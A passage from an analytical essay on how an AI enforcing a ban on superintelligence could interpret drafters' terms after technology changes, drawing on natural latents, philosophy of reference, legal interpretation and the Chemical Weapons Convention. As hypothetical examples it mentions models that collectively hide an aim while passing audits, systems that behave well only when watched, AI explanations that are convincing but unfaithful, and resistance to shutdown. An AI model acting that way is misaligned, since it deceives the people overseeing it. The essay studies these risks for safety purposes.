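The Statement on Superintelligence would keep the ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety. An enforcing AI could judge consensus as a human simulator would, by predicting what scientists will conclude from the evidence they have. If a developer had tampered with the evidence, the AI might detect the fraud and still report, accurately, that scientists agreed. Taken literally, the condition would then require lifting the ban, even though the consensus rested on doctored evidence. A direct translator would report whether the system itself is safe, but nobody yet knows how to train one reliably. The drafters would also have to decide that they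 wanted its answer even when it contradicted the scientists.

### What past judgements can settle

Mistaken human judgements can still be informative if one knows what the person believed at the time. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows when such judgements are enough to determine what a person would want in every situation, including those the person would misunderstand.

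In the model, each thing an AI might do is a list of features with strengths. The true value of a behaviour is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much a person likes or dislikes that feature. But the person's verdict depends on the features they think they see. In one example, a child named Alice rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Because the stories mix these features in sufficiently different ways, algebra gives only one possible set of values for how much she likes each: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. A storyteller could use these values to predict her opinion of a story unlike any she has heard.

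In another of their examples, an evaluator rates pieces of computer code. One piece contains a security hole that the evaluator doesn't notice, and none of the others appears to have one, so the ratings contain no information about how the evaluator feels about security holes. They are compatible with values that *reward* security holes, and an AI trained on the ratings could acquire those values. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator does spot a hole solves the problem, even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

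In general, the feature list of every possible behaviour must be a weighted combination of the feature lists that the person believed they were judging. Lang and Forré call a model of the person that meets this condition *complete*. Prior knowledge can replace some of the examples. If we know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons exactly as much, three of Alice's stories are enough.

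Lang and Forré's second result concerns richer ontologies. Nobody can write down the full list of features a person uses, but an AI's own concepts may be able to stand in for it. This works if a linear translation, one that only takes weighted sums, turns the AI's features into the person's and also reproduces the person's beliefs about what they saw. If the richer description is complete, the person's old judgements determine the right values in it exactly. The extra concepts usually leave more room for ambiguity, so more judgements are needed. Lang and Forré suggest building the richer description from a large general-purpose AI model, but present this as a preliminary idea and have not tested it.

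An enforcing AI could treat the cases the drafters discussed as judgements of this kind and extend them to new combinations of familiar features, but not to a feature that no drafter had noticed. Asking people at the time helps less than it seems to. Demski and Garrabrant compare a much more capable system to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler's picture of the world may make no sense, and the adult could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking questions in the right way.

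### Concepts that every good model must contain

So far the translation has depended on knowing something about both models, but a drafter in 2026 knows nothing about the models of 2076. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make all the same predictions even if their internal parts are quite different, which suggests that the drafter can't be sure what parts a future model will have. The problem appears even in factor analysis, a simple statistical method that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, finds that the factors remain partly undetermined even when the analyst knows how many there are.

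Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify a class of concepts that avoid this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might see there. But their models may use completely different *latent variables*, which are unobserved quantities that an agent uses to explain its observations. The paper asks when Alice, without knowing Bob's variable, can be certain that hers can be calculated from it.

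Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. The first, **mediation**, is that once you know the variable, X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂ any further. Early throws of a loaded die, for example, help you predict later ones only by revealing how the die is loaded, so they don't help if you already know that. The second, **redundancy**, is that you can work out the variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, as you can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of a photograph of its frame. They assume that Bob's variable, whatever it is, at least satisfies mediation, since otherwise his model wouldn't fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂.

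Suppose Alice's variable is a natural latent with two possible values, hot and cold. She can read the value from X₁ or from X₂, and the two readings always agree. Bob makes the same predictions about observations, so he also expects the two readings to agree. If Bob's variable left open whether the value was hot or cold, looking at X₁ would settle it and give him new information about X₂. But mediation means that once Bob knows his own variable, X₁ gives him no further information about X₂. So Bob's variable must determine whether Alice's is hot or cold, and she can be sure of this without having seen his model.

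No weaker condition would guarantee that Alice's variable can be calculated from Bob's. Bob is free to use X₁ as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because once he knows X₁, seeing it again can't tell him anything about X₂. For Alice's variable to be calculable from his in that case, she must be able to read it from X₁ alone. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so she must also be able to read it from X₂ alone. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition. The result assumes that Alice knows nothing else about Bob. If she knew, for instance, that he had learned his concepts from human writing, a weaker condition might be enough, and Wentworth and Lorell note that in practice people and AI systems seem to end up with many of the same concepts.

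The main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring either of two regions that are not too close together gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy nearly holds. Mediation nearly holds too, because the molecules move chaotically, and once you know the temperature, knowing the exact state of one region adds almost nothing to what you know about the other. You can therefore work out the temperature from any theory that fully explains what the two regions have in common, even if the theory has no word for temperature and contains no atoms. An agent whose goal refers only to temperature should therefore be able to keep that goal when its theory of physics changes.

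Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every degree of bias equally likely at the start. The concept is which side comes up more often. The two batches nearly always have the same answer, and seeing the first leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the second's answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Their theorem ensures that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits. Almost all the uncertainty comes from coins that are very nearly fair. Disputes over an unlock condition would arise in similarly borderline cases, because people who want the ban lifted will bring forward the case that only just qualifies.

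Many parts of the world have no natural latent between them. An exact natural latent between two parts, X₁ and X₂, exists only when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and that shared value explains the whole connection between them. The guarantee can also fail when two agents disagree slightly about the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with two strings of a million bits, which are copies of each other in one world and unrelated in another. Each agent believes in a different one of these worlds but gives the other a tiny probability. This makes their predictions close by a standard measure, but their natural latents can still be completely different.

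In the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one reader doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would ever differ in this way, and another wondered whether the concepts should stay the same when the evidence shifts. Still, an enforcing AI could plausibly assign a tiny probability to something the drafters believed firmly.

The theory is also new. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* concerns whether, whenever there is an approximate natural latent that involves some randomness, there is also one that doesn't. A step in the original proof was invalid, and a new proof appeared only in August 2026. A machine that was built on the original proof and refused to change its goals would have kept relying on the invalid step.

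### Applying the results to the invented clause

None of these researchers wrote about AI bans. The discussion below applies their results to Systems X, Y and Z, and going from toy models to real AI systems is a large extrapolation.

System X changes its weights whenever it is switched on. Suppose the drafters' model has two states for an AI: "in training", when its weights change and the public can't use it, and "released", when the public uses it and its weights stay fixed. Suppose also that the enforcing AI's sensors report whether an AI's weights are changing and whether the public is using it. For System X, the sensors report both at once, and that reading has zero probability in every state of the drafters' model. The mismatch that de Blanc's method minimises is therefore infinite for every possible φ, so the method can't be used to choose between translations.

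This did not happen in the corridor example because every view in the longer corridor also occurs in the shorter one. A cruder sensor that reported only whether the weights were changing would make the sum finite. The readings would then fit "in training" better, but the old model also predicts that training stops on release, so the answer would depend on which of these errors happened to be larger.

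The other half of the clause, about the system's goals, holds up better. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a process preserves some features and scrambles everything else, so the preserved features are roughly a natural latent between an earlier and a later state. If System X's goals change much more slowly than its other habits, auditors could read the same goals from its weights in January or in March, and "its goals" would still be a usable term. If the goals change as fast as the audit proceeds, the term fails, and the enforcing AI cannot repair it by reinterpreting it. Auditors could therefore test whether the term is usable by measuring how quickly the goals change.

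For System Y, the group of small models with a shared aim, the clause as written is trivial to translate because every old term has an obvious counterpart. If φ maps each term to that counterpart, System Y satisfies a condition that 5,000 harmless models satisfied.

The group's aim might still be a natural latent, but over different parts of the world. An auditor might be able to read it from any sufficiently long stretch of the messages between the models, but not from any one model. The theorem doesn't help choose the parts, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide up what they observe. The drafters divided what they observed into individual models. On Lang and Forré's account, too, if the drafters never considered a group aim, their judgements contain no information about group aims, just as the code ratings contained none about security holes.

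System Z is a program without weights that comes with a mathematical proof of its limits. "Weights" is a poor candidate for a natural latent because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so you can't recover them from samples of what a system does. A future theory of AI therefore need not include them. "What the system does when someone orders it to stop", for example, is a better candidate, because separate samples of the system's behaviour should give the same answer. That would fail for a system that behaved well only when watched, which is one of the cases that matter most for a ban.

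### A correct translation can still miss the danger

In System Y nothing went wrong with the translation, and the outcome was still a false unlock. The corridor example can fail in the same way. Suppose the robot's owner wanted it at the right end to block a door there, and the door turns out to be in the fourth of the five cells. De Blanc's method sends the robot to the fifth. He mentions standing one step from the end as a conceivable, though less natural, answer, but the method could not select it. The procedure for choosing φ compares only the movements and sensor readings in the two models. It never uses U or the owner's reason for choosing U.

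The FLOP limit is an even clearer example. An enforcing AI could count arithmetic steps correctly through any number of revolutions in AI research, but as methods improved, the limit would still stop indicating how dangerous an AI is.

De Blanc justifies looking for a close match between the two models by noting that both describe the same reality. Wentworth and Lorell similarly require that Alice and Bob expect the same observations. The corridor always had five cells, and the gas does not change when physicists revise their theory of it. But the changes that threaten an AI ban are often changes in the world itself, because people build things that did not exist when the drafters wrote. In every case the drafters knew, a system with a clean audit of its weights may also have been safe. A new kind of system could have a clean audit and be unsafe, even if the translation preserves the meaning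 of "clean audit" perfectly.

A drafter could use these results to check whether people with a different theory of AI could still identify what a term refers to. "Temperature" passes, "weights" does not, and "the system's goals" passes under conditions that auditors could test. Whether the term still corresponds to the danger is a separate question that depends on what the ban was for. The robot's owner could have settled the question of the fifth cell by saying that the robot was there to block the door.

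## How philosophy and law apply old words to new cases

Courts often have to apply a text to things its authors never imagined, usually without being able to ask them what they wanted. Philosophers of language have studied the more basic question of whether an old word has any correct application in such a case.

### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined an animal that looks, feels and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or dies and comes back to life. Nothing people have ever said or done with the word "cat" determines whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the term nor any fact about the world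 determines whether the term applies.

Technical definitions can also leave it unclear whether a word applies to a new case. Waismann pointed out that chemists could define gold by the lines in its spectrum, and asked what they would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.

Open texture is different from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a sharp boundary can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres (Shapiro and Roberts's figure). Drafters can also anticipate vagueness. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) gives the example of a rule that drivers must use their lights after dark, which will obviously cause arguments about dusk. Nobody can remove open texture in this way, because nobody knows in advance what will cause the doubt. Vagueness and open texture differ in much the same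 way as an outdated number and a failed concept. Writing "10^24 FLOP" instead of "very large" made the invented clause less vague, but it is still unclear how the clause applies to System X, the AI that never stops learning.

Shapiro and Roberts suggest that some words depend on assumptions about the normal case, and that their open texture shows when an assumption fails. People could once assume that the woman who produced an egg also gave birth to the child, so "mother" needed no further definition until reproductive technology separated the two roles. In the invented clause, "training run" assumes that training ends, and the audit condition assumes that whatever has the weights also has the goals. Drafters could look for such problems by listing their assumptions, though they would find only the ones they could imagine failing.

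Speakers can settle a new case by simply deciding whether the word applies, letting the word take on two meanings, or coining new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Everyday speech can manage for decades with a word that has two meanings, but once System X passes the limit, an AI enforcing the ban must treat it as either legal or illegal.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters for a ban. An enforcing AI that is unsure about System X because it lacks information can investigate further, but if the meaning of "training run" has a gap, investigation won't help and somebody has to choose what the term covers.

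### Vehicles in the park

The best-known legal discussion of the problem is Hart's (1958) example, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, of a rule against taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart thought that a general word has a *core* of settled cases and a *penumbra* of doubtful ones. Schauer says this idea owes a good deal to Waismann. Logic can't settle a case in the penumbra, because it does not determine what counts as a vehicle. Hart wrote that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", and the decision has to draw on some view of what the rule ought to be.

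Hart also described how a judge might avoid this responsibility. The judge picks out a few features of a standard vehicle, such as running on land, carrying a person and moving under its own power, and treats them as the definition. An electric toy car then counts as a vehicle and a bicycle doesn't. An enforcing AI that learned its concepts from the training runs of 2026 could easily make the same mistake. If every run in its examples ended with a finished model, it might decide that System X is not in training.

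The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that words alone don't settle even a rule's core cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to Hart, he considered Hart's rule against vehicles in a park. He supposed that local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal there, and that other residents, who considered it an eyesore, invoked the rule. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep out a war memorial.

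Fuller's second example is a fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could free the passenger and fine the other man while remaining faithful to the law, because the rule was aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom. This is *purposive reading*, which means applying a rule according to its purpose when its wording doesn't settle the case or would defeat that purpose.

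Fuller also argued that some cases seem easy because every likely purpose of the rule leads to the same answer. The park rule may exist to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot, but a noisy car is a problem either way, so nobody needs to ask which purpose the rule serves.

Schauer agrees that a rule's words can conflict with its purpose, but thinks Fuller undermined his example by denying that words have a meaning apart from their particular context. The truck in it is a problem only because everyone knows that a truck is a vehicle. If the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have mentioned the rule.

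He also distinguishes a failure of language from a failure of law. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined a bird that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes, leaving us with no idea what to call it. We know what to call Fuller's truck, but applying the rule to it gives a bad result. System X is a case like the goldfinch. System Y, the 5,000 small models that each pass their audits while the group pursues an aim of its own, is more like the truck. But anyone in the park can see that the truck is a memorial, whereas System Y's audits would look normal.

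### What fixes a word's reference

How much a reader can work out from words alone depends on what connects a word to things in the world. On the descriptive view, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers have in mind. Putnam (1973) argued against this by imagining Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical make-up. Before modern chemistry, people on the two planets would have described water in the same way but been talking about the liquid on their own planet. On Putnam's view, "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people call water, even if nobody knows yet what that nature is.

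The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (1982) says in *Genes* that he can talk about weasels without being able to tell them from stoats, because he belongs to a community in which other people can tell them apart.

Putnam's view is attractive for an AI ban because it would let drafters refer to things they don't yet understand. On the descriptive view, "training run" covers only what fits the drafters' picture of one, whereas on Putnam's view it covers whatever was actually happening in the runs they knew about, and later researchers can discover its boundaries. Arbital's sensible machine uses the same reasoning when it concludes that carbon was always nuclei with six protons.

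However, any sample belongs to many kinds at once. Kitcher notes that someone who names a tiger by pointing at one is also pointing at a mammal and a carnivore. The name refers to tigers because the speaker would refuse to apply it to many other mammals. Similarly, the large training runs of 2025 were examples both of adjusting a network's weights and of giving a computer new abilities. The automated search that produced System Z, the program with no weights and a proof of its safety, is an example only of the second. Which kind the drafters meant depends on whether they would have called such a search training, and they may never have thought about it.

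It is also unclear whether AI terms name natural kinds. Shapiro and Roberts point out that people classify things according to their interests. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Scientists can plausibly discover what gold is, but there may be no hidden fact about what a car is, and the term "training run" seems more like "car" than "gold" in this respect.

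Some old scientific terms rested on a mistake. Many 18th-century chemists believed that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned. Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which things burned unusually well and named it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without its phlogiston. The gas was oxygen. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so the description doesn't fit anything, but Priestley was surely talking about oxygen when he reported what it was like to breathe the gas.

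Kitcher argues that the same expression can refer on some occasions and not on others. Scientists try to refer to what other people refer to, to name natural kinds, and to refer to things they can specify. When these aims conflict, different ones can take priority on different occasions. Priestley referred to oxygen when he meant the gas in his apparatus, and to nothing when he meant whatever is left after phlogiston leaves the air. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) gives phlogiston theory more credit, arguing that it got part of the causal structure of the world right and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring.

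The word "goals" in the invented clause could turn out to be like "phlogiston", a term from a theory that was later rejected. Suppose researchers in 2076 agree that AI systems contain nothing like goals, only habits that vary with the situation. On the descriptive view, no audit could ever identify a system's goals, so the ban would last forever. On Kitcher's view, a drafter who used the word with a particular system in mind, perhaps one that kept resisting shutdown, may have been referring to something real that auditors could still look for.

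Somebody has to decide which uses of the word count. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, describes this as a retrospection problem, because the beliefs that supposedly fixed the reference are chosen afterwards, and not by the people who used the term. This does no harm to Priestley, but it would matter a great deal if an AI enforcing the ban decided in 2076 what the drafters had been referring to in 2026.

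Philosophers often argue that a term refers to something and then draw a conclusion about another matter, such as what exists. In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich argue that the step from reference to the further conclusion is always left undefended, whatever theory of reference is used. Suppose we established that "weights" in an AI ban refers to whatever stores a system's goals. It would not follow that the ban should end once auditors can read it, because the drafters might have cared more about safety than about what a word refers to.

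### Four readings of the invented clause

When a rule's terms no longer fit, a reader has four main options. A *literal reading* uses the words as the drafters first understood them. A *referential reading* follows Putnam and applies the words to the underlying thing they named. A *purposive reading* interprets the words by the rule's purpose. In *consultation*, the reader asks the drafters or, if they are gone, their successors.

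The table shows each method applied to the invented clause. The purposive reading is based on the assumption that the drafters wanted to prevent powerful AI whose goals nobody can check.

| Reading | System X (never stops learning) | System Y (5,000 small models) | System Z (program with a safety proof) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | No clear answer, because the drafters assumed that training ends | Each audit succeeds, so the ban ends | Probably legal, because the search trains no weights |
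| Referential | One continuous run, illegal after about two years | Ban stays if "model" named whatever has the goals, and ends if it named each network | Illegal until auditors can read goals in its code, if "training" named any process that gives a computer new abilities |
| Purposive | Legal while it is weak, and after that only if audits keep up with its changes | Ban stays | Probably legal |
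| Consultation | The people asked choose how to count runs | Ban ends unless someone thinks to ask | The people asked decide whether a proof is enough |

Reading the condition literally would wrongly lift the ban for System Y and give the right answer for System Z only by luck. Consultation helps when the words obviously fail, as with System X. It helps least with System Y, because every word seems to fit and the enforcing AI has no reason to ask anyone.

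The purposive reading does best in the table, but partly because the example reveals that System Y has a hidden aim. In practice, the enforcing AI would see 5,000 clean audits. Knowing the purpose would help only if it led the AI to wonder whether a group of models could have goals that none of its members has.

The result also depends on how one states the purpose. If the aim was to prevent AI whose goals nobody can check, System Z's proof may be a good substitute for an audit. But Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power, and a proof about one program's behaviour would not help with either. Fuller's account of easy cases suggests relying confidently on purpose only when all the likely purposes lead to the same answer. All of them imply that System Y should not end the ban, but they lead to different answers about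 System Z.

### How courts keep old texts working

Legal scholars have tried to describe how a court can depart from the original understanding of a text without replacing it. Lawrence Lessig's *Fidelity in Translation* (1993) compares the judge to a translator, who has to change the words to preserve the meaning. The judge first works out what the text meant in its original setting, then looks for the reading that would preserve that meaning in the present.

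The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that tapping a suspect's telephone was not a search because the agents had not entered his property. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. When the amendment was written, the government generally had to enter a home to find out what people said there, so a rule against intrusion also protected private conversation. Wiretapping let agents listen without entering, so a court that wanted to preserve that protection had to extend the rule to wiretaps. The Court abandoned its 1928 approach in 1967.

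When Lessig translates an old rule, he considers what it did for people. De Blanc's method compares only how two models of the world behave, so it lacked this information when it sent the robot to the fifth cell.

Orin Kerr's *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) uses the balance of power between police and suspects as a guide to applying the amendment to new technology. When technology makes it easier for police to gather evidence, courts tighten the rules to restore the earlier balance. In 2001, for example, the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before using a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house. Courts also loosen the rules when technology helps criminals. In 1925, because cars let smugglers move evidence quickly, the Court allowed police with good reason for suspicion to search a car without a warrant.

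Kerr's approach suits the numerical limits in an AI ban, which officials could lower as better methods made each FLOP more dangerous. The text should record how much risk the drafters accepted in 2026, because the enforcing AI would need to know this. The approach is less useful for ending a ban, because it restores the balance that existed when the rule was written, while an unlock condition is supposed to lift the ban when the situation has changed for good.

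Treaties raise the same question between countries. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate part of the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that this covered only trade in goods. In 2009 the International Court of Justice ruled that the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce" and that commerce now included carrying tourists. The court reasoned that countries that use a generic term in a treaty meant to last a very long time must know its meaning is likely to evolve, so judges should generally presume that they intended this. However, the court did not accept that Costa Rican police boats were engaged in commerce.

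Judge Leonid Skotnikov agreed about tourism but based his conclusion on how the two countries had behaved, since Costa Rican boats had been carrying tourists for years. Such evidence is easier to check than a presumption about intentions in 1858, but it exists only once the parties have dealt with the new activity for some time.

Both draft treaties on superintelligence have unlimited duration, so the court's presumption could apply to a general term such as "training". An evolving meaning would help with System X but would also make the treaty less predictable. Instead of relying on the presumption, drafters can state which terms may evolve and which keep their 2026 meaning. National courts face the same choice with statutes. In 2003, Britain's highest court extended a law on embryos to ones created without fertilisation.

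Under the doctrine of *cy-près*, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", a court can redirect a charitable trust to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible to carry out. Courts have traditionally also required evidence that the donor had a general charitable aim beyond the particular project.

The Boston abolitionist Francis Jackson left money to build public opposition to slavery, but the United States abolished slavery before the courts had settled a dispute over his will. Because the trust had achieved its purpose, the highest court in Massachusetts looked for the next closest one, and in 1867 it redirected the money to helping people who had been freed. The decision was humane, but it would be a worrying model for an AI enforcing a ban. Once the danger had ended, an AI that followed this model would find another danger to guard against.

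Judges can be strict about what counts as impossible. Beryl Buck left a fortune for the benefit of Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. The foundation in charge argued that the money would do more good in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 a judge refused to let it spend the money there because spending it in Marin was still possible.

An enforcing AI that followed cy-près could depart from the clause only when nobody could carry it out. This might free System Z if researchers had stopped working on weights and the required audit could never exist. It would not help with System Y, because auditors can carry out the clause perfectly. Cy-près can therefore correct some false locks but not false unlocks.

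### Detailed rules and general standards

Drafters can reduce the need for these methods by choosing their words differently. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles this before people act, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves much of it to a court afterwards.

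Rules cost more to write than standards, because the drafters must do the research in advance, but they are cheaper to follow and apply. If a rule costs 100 units to write and 1 to apply each time, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply, the rule is cheaper overall once there are more than 30 cases. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards suit rare or varied ones.

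This helps explain why the drafters of the superintelligence treaties wrote detailed limits on training but were vague about ending the ban. The limits apply to many developers all the time, while the ban ends only once, under conditions that nobody can describe yet. The people who decide to end it will know far more than the drafters did.

Standards have problems too. For a time in the 1990s, Montana required drivers only to keep to a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed, which Schauer uses as an example of language so vague that it may have no clear applications. The state's supreme court struck the law down in 1998 because drivers could not tell in advance what was legal. Kaplow notes that courts can make a standard more precise by deciding many cases, since each precedent works as a small rule. But an enforcing AI might decide only one case about lifting the ban, and a mistake could be impossible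 to reverse. Kaplow's comparison is also mainly about the cost of information, and it doesn't settle how far to trust the decision-maker.

### How much power to give the reader

This is the main dispute between literal and purposive reading. Schauer argues that we sometimes have to accept a bad result from a literal reading, because the alternative is to let judges, officials or police officers rewrite a rule to fit what they think best, and they may be mistaken. Hart adds that in criminal law, fairness may justify giving a word the meaning that would occur to an ordinary person, even if this defeats other values. In 1931 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a law against transporting stolen vehicles. Developers under an AI ban would have a similar interest in knowing what is illegal before they build it. Outsiders can also check a literal reading more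 easily than a claim about a rule's purpose.

The objection to literal reading is that it can produce absurd or unjust results. In 1889 a New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit from his grandfather, whom he had murdered. The law on wills contained no exception for murderers, and the judges on both sides agreed that, read literally, it gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it. A literal reading of the invented clause would be similarly hard to defend if clean audits of System Y's models ended the ban even though everyone could see that the models were planning together.

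Literal reading also restrains the reader less than it appears to. Hart thought many decisions that critics called mechanical were deliberate choices in favour of conservative policies. A literal reader must still choose whether to count System X's operation as one endless run or as a new run each day, and can present either choice as simply following the text.

Schauer's argument for accepting bad results is strongest when somebody else can correct them later. If a court applies a bad statute to the letter, the legislature can amend it, and if a court misreads a statute's purpose, a higher court can often overrule the decision. An AI enforcer with fixed goals and no superior would remove both safeguards, leaving obsolete rules and mistakes about purpose uncorrected. Who interprets the rules may therefore matter more than the method of interpretation.

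In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that fixing an AI's values in advance is not enough to keep it aligned as it becomes more capable and enters new situations. Part of the argument is that the concepts people use to express their values can split. Suppose developers train an AI to value transparency, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The AI later learns to produce clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it actually reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean clear explanation or faithful explanation, and the original training can't distinguish them because the difference didn't exist at the time. "Consent" splits in a similar way when an AI builds so much trust with its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused.

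Spizzirri thinks retraining on new data will not solve this, because people will still express their preferences in the old vocabulary. A ban that lasted "until AI systems are transparent to regulators" would be open to this kind of false unlock.

Purposive reading offers a partial answer. Regulators who ask for transparency presumably want to know what a system is really doing, so they would choose faithful explanation once someone pointed out the difference. Spizzirri could reply that a purpose is also stated in words, and that "what a system is really doing" may itself split into several concepts. More general words plausibly split less often, but the argument doesn't establish whether they do.

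Spizzirri says the failure occurs at "closure," when a specification stops updating in response to what it governs. Spizzirri proposes an AI whose values keep developing through interaction with people and the consequences of its actions, but accepts that whether anyone can build one is an open question. An AI enforcing a ban would then have to give up the resistance to change that Goertzel and Forethought rely on to prevent tampering. Spizzirri allows that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool that has a limited task and people monitoring it. A program that audits weights and reports to a council might qualify, but Goertzel's AI Nanny, with its robots and worldwide surveillance, would not.

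## Weapons treaties written to cover unknown technology

Drafters of arms treaties have sometimes written rules for weapons that nobody could yet describe, whereas courts deal with new cases one at a time, after they arise. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, defines what it bans so broadly that a new poison falls under the ban as soon as someone invents it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 instead committed the United States and the Soviet Union to discuss new technology when it arrived. Both approaches have since been tested by real cases.

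### A broad definition and three lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in an artillery shell.

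A *general purpose criterion* is a treaty clause that defines what it bans by intended use, not by a list of items. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lists only the permitted purposes, not the forbidden ones. The ban therefore covers any new hostile use of a chemical, even one that no drafter thought of.

The convention also has three lists of named chemicals, called schedules, which identify the chemicals that countries must report and inspectors must check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, and the other two cover chemicals with more peaceful uses. The annex that contains the schedules, reprinted in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

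The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 takes a similar approach to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. It bans them "whatever their origin or method of production", unless peaceful purposes justify the types and quantities held. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same phrase. Chemists can now make many toxins without the organisms that produce them in nature, and a ban on only those extracted from organisms would have missed these. But the biological convention has no lists and no inspectorate, so its members have no routine way to check that others obey it.

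A similar phrase would have helped with part of the invented clause. If the ban had covered AI systems of a certain power "whatever their method of production", nobody would have needed to decide whether the search that produced System Z was a kind of training. But the phrase only covers new ways of making something. Whoever applies it must still be able to recognise a toxin, or a system of that power.

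### Novichok in Salisbury

The Novichoks are several families of nerve agents that Soviet scientists began developing in the 1970s. None of them was in the schedules on 4 March 2018, when someone used one in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent. The attack also put his daughter and a police officer in hospital. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent.

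Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), though the organisation kept the name and structure in a classified report. A later OPCW decision, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), describes the chemical as "a toxic chemical that is unscheduled".

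The attack was illegal even though the nerve agent was not listed. Nerve agents block an enzyme that the nervous system needs, which is a chemical action on life processes, and assassination is not a permitted purpose. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, credit the general purpose criterion with keeping the convention relevant, because it bans purposes rather than particular technologies.

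Salisbury is weaker evidence for broad drafting than it first appears. Costanzi and Koblentz report that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but left them off the lists for fear of exposing intelligence sources and advertising a new class of nerve agents. The definition therefore covered known agents that had been deliberately left off the lists, and Novichoks kill in much the same way as sarin, which was on the original list. A harder test would be a weapon that harmed people in a way the drafters had never heard of. Listing forbidden techniques in an AI ban would likewise show developers which ones were worth trying.

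### What the missing listing cost

Countries may make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, such as testing protective equipment. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a country must describe each new facility at least 180 days before work begins, report every year on past and planned work, accept inspections, and notify the OPCW when it transfers a listed chemical to another country. Research and medical laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year are exempt.

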